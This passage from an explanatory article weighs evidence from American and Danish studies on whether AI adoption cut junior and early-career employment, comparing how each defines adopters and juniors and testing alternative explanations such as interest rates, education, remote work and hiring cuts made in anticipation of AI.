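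Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop of about four junior hires a quarter as about 80 percent, because they compare it with an average of 5.1. That average appears to cover all firms, most of them much smaller than the adopters. The average adopter hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so its junior hiring fell by about 25 percent. This smaller percentage also fits the employment figures better. Four fewer hires and one fewer departure leave an adopter about three juniors short each quarter, or 17 after six quarters, which is about 8 percent of the roughly 226 juniors the average adopter had.

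### Whether the decline came before adoption

The timing makes it harder to attribute the decline to adoption. The main comparison counts a firm as an adopter for the whole period, even if it posted its first integrator advert in 2025. Junior employment at these firms began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, when only about 5 percent of them had posted such an advert.

Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore also tracked junior employment at each firm before and after the quarter of its first advert. In the two years before the advert, junior employment did not diverge from the level at other firms. It began to fall about two quarters after the advert and was 8 percent lower after two years.

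Taken alone, this is good evidence that adoption came first, but it is hard to reconcile with the main result. By mid-2024, junior employment across the whole group was down 9 percent, although only about 300 of the 10,433 firms had posted their first advert by mid-2022. Much of the decline must therefore have come either before firms adopted, which the second analysis should have shown, or faster after adoption than that analysis suggests.

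Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that the date of the advert only roughly indicates when a firm started using AI. Their study is strong evidence that these firms cut back on junior workers, but weaker evidence that adopting AI was the cause.

The industry controls do not rule out other causes either. About half of the adopters are in information or professional services, and the comparison of juniors with seniors removes only trends shared by a whole sector. The information sector includes both software companies and newspapers, so if software companies hired too many juniors during the pandemic and then stopped, the controls would remove only part of that effect.

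### The early-career share in Denmark

In Denmark, early-career employment has also declined in several exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and marketing. Humlum and Vestergaard checked whether workplaces that encourage chatbots were responsible, and found that the share of early-career workers changed in the same way there as at other workplaces. Their estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point.

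The Danish result conflicts with the American one. Early-career workers make up about 8 percent of employment in the Danish data. If their number fell by 9 percent and nothing else changed, their share would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, twice the largest fall consistent with the Danish estimates.

Humlum and Vestergaard then calculated how much of the national decline these workplaces could explain. About 43 percent of workplaces encourage chatbots. If the early-career share at all of them fell by the full third of a point, the overall share would fall by:

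0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

The actual fall between October 2022 and December 2024 was about 0.6 points, so encouragement can explain less than a quarter of it.

The 0.33-point limit applies only to the effect of employers' encouragement, and many people use chatbots without it. Chatbot use was only 36 percentage points higher at encouraging workplaces. If the loss of early-career jobs depends on how many people use chatbots, wherever they work, then a loss of 0.33 points from 36 points more use implies a loss of about 0.9 points if every worker used them. If 60 percent of workers use chatbots, the loss could be as much as 0.55 points, nearly the whole decline. The Danish data therefore show that encouraging employers did not cut early-career jobs more than others, but they cannot rule out that chatbots reduced these jobs everywhere.

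A similar calculation for the United States shows that Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters employ too few people to explain the gap in the payroll data. These firms account for 16 percent of employment, so a 9 percent fall in their junior employment lowers total junior employment by only about 1.4 percent. If AI caused most of the 19 percent gap for young workers in exposed occupations, most of the effect must have come from firms that never advertised for an AI integrator.

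### Interest rates and the decline before ChatGPT

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that interest rates explain the decline better than AI does. According to Brookings, they found that adverts for exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. American interest rates had started to rise in March. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, that conditions in exposed occupations had worsened before the release.

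In their summary of the payroll study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. When they also controlled for how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates in the full study, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 18 percentage points. Occupations that depend heavily on interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI.

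The control for interest rates is less convincing than the continued widening. It relies on how employment responded to interest rates before 2020, mostly in industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how the increases of 2022 affected office work. Hosseini and Lichtinger did a similar check on adopting firms and found that unexpected interest rate increases between 2015 and 2021 did not reduce junior employment more at these firms than at other firms. But the increases of 2022 and 2023 were much larger than any in that period.

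The Stanford researchers find that exposed occupations were on a different path before ChatGPT. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level, relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

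This is a good argument against a simple return to normal, because such a return should have stopped at the old level. It does not rule out other lasting changes that began around the same time.

### Education and remote work

Of the alternative explanations, education shrinks the estimates most. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so comparing the most and least exposed occupations partly compares graduate jobs with non-graduate jobs. When the Stanford researchers controlled for the share of graduates, the 18-point gap fell to 9 points and was only marginally significant. Among firms observed since 2021 instead of 2018, the same control reduced the gap from 19 points to 6, which was not distinguishable from zero.

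The interpretation of these figures depends on why graduate jobs did badly. If the pandemic disrupted young graduates' education and made them less attractive to employers, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. If AI is best at what universities teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The researchers found that young workers also fared worse in AI-exposed occupations with few graduates, so education cannot be the whole explanation.

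Remote work might also have discouraged employers from hiring beginners, who are harder to train remotely. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used data from Revelio Labs, as Hosseini and Lichtinger did, and found that the link between AI exposure and a smaller junior share of new hires largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. When the Stanford researchers repeated the analysis with payroll data, the link with AI grew stronger and the link with remote work disappeared. Both teams used the same models, so their results probably differ because of the data or how each team identified juniors.

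### Hiring less in anticipation of AI

Firms may also have cut junior hiring before AI did much of the work, because they expected that it soon would. Suppose a law firm expects AI to review contracts within two years. If it hires ten trainees to do that work now, it may have to dismiss them later. Hiring five would cost less, even if staff are overworked until the AI is ready. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that such expectations explain why the decline in junior hiring began so soon after ChatGPT's release.

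Hosseini and Lichtinger point out that companies mentioned AI three times as often in calls with investors by the second quarter of 2023, and that some announced changes to their hiring. IBM, for instance, said it would pause hiring for jobs it expected AI to replace. Firms also hired less instead of dismissing people, which fits the explanation that they expected AI to replace some jobs. But firms also tend to hire less when interest rates rise, and executives can cite AI to make a hiring freeze look better. Hosseini and Lichtinger say they cannot test the explanation directly with their data.

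Employers' expectations about AI could also explain the Danish result. If employers cut hiring because they expect AI to improve, those that do not yet encourage chatbots may cut it just as much as those that do. As Humlum and Vestergaard note, comparing the two groups would then understate AI's effect. But a slowdown unrelated to AI would produce the same result. Data on what each employer expected from AI before it changed its hiring would help distinguish these explanations. Hiring could recover if employers expected too much of AI.

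### How the definition of an adopter matters

The American and Danish studies that compare adopters with other employers use very different definitions:

| | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | Firms that advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work | Workplaces that encourage staff to use chatbots |
| How common they are | 3.7% of firms | About 43% of workplaces |
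| Workers studied | Entry-level and junior positions, about 41% of adopters' staff | Early-career workers, about 8% of employment |
| Data end | March 2025 | December 2024 |
| Result | About 9% less junior employment | No change in the early-career share |

These definitions could produce the disagreement even if AI had the same effects in both countries. In a hypothetical group of 100 equal-sized firms, 16 redesign their work around AI and cut junior jobs by 9 percent, 27 encourage chatbot use but change little else, and 57 do neither. An economist who looks for integrator adverts compares the 16 with the rest and finds a 9 percent fall. An economist who asks about encouragement compares the first two groups, 43 firms in total, with the other 57. The average fall among the 43 is only 3.3 percent (16 ÷ 43 × 9). The Danish estimates rule out falls of more than about 4 percent, so they could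 fail to detect a fall of this size.

The two definitions of adoption also differ in how much selection affects them. A firm that recruits an AI integrator has probably decided to change how it works, and may have planned to employ fewer juniors as part of the same strategy. Danish workplaces that encourage chatbot use look much like those that don't, so selection is less of a concern there. A third definition, based on spending, identifies small, fast-growing American firms as adopters, and entry-level headcount rose at those firms.

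Studies also define "junior" differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger count many people well past their first job as junior, and earlier research that counted everyone below management as junior found a rising junior share at firms investing in AI. Under such a broad definition, a firm could stop recruiting graduates and still have a stable junior share. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to apply several definitions of adoption to the same firms, using data that include each new recruit's age and experience.
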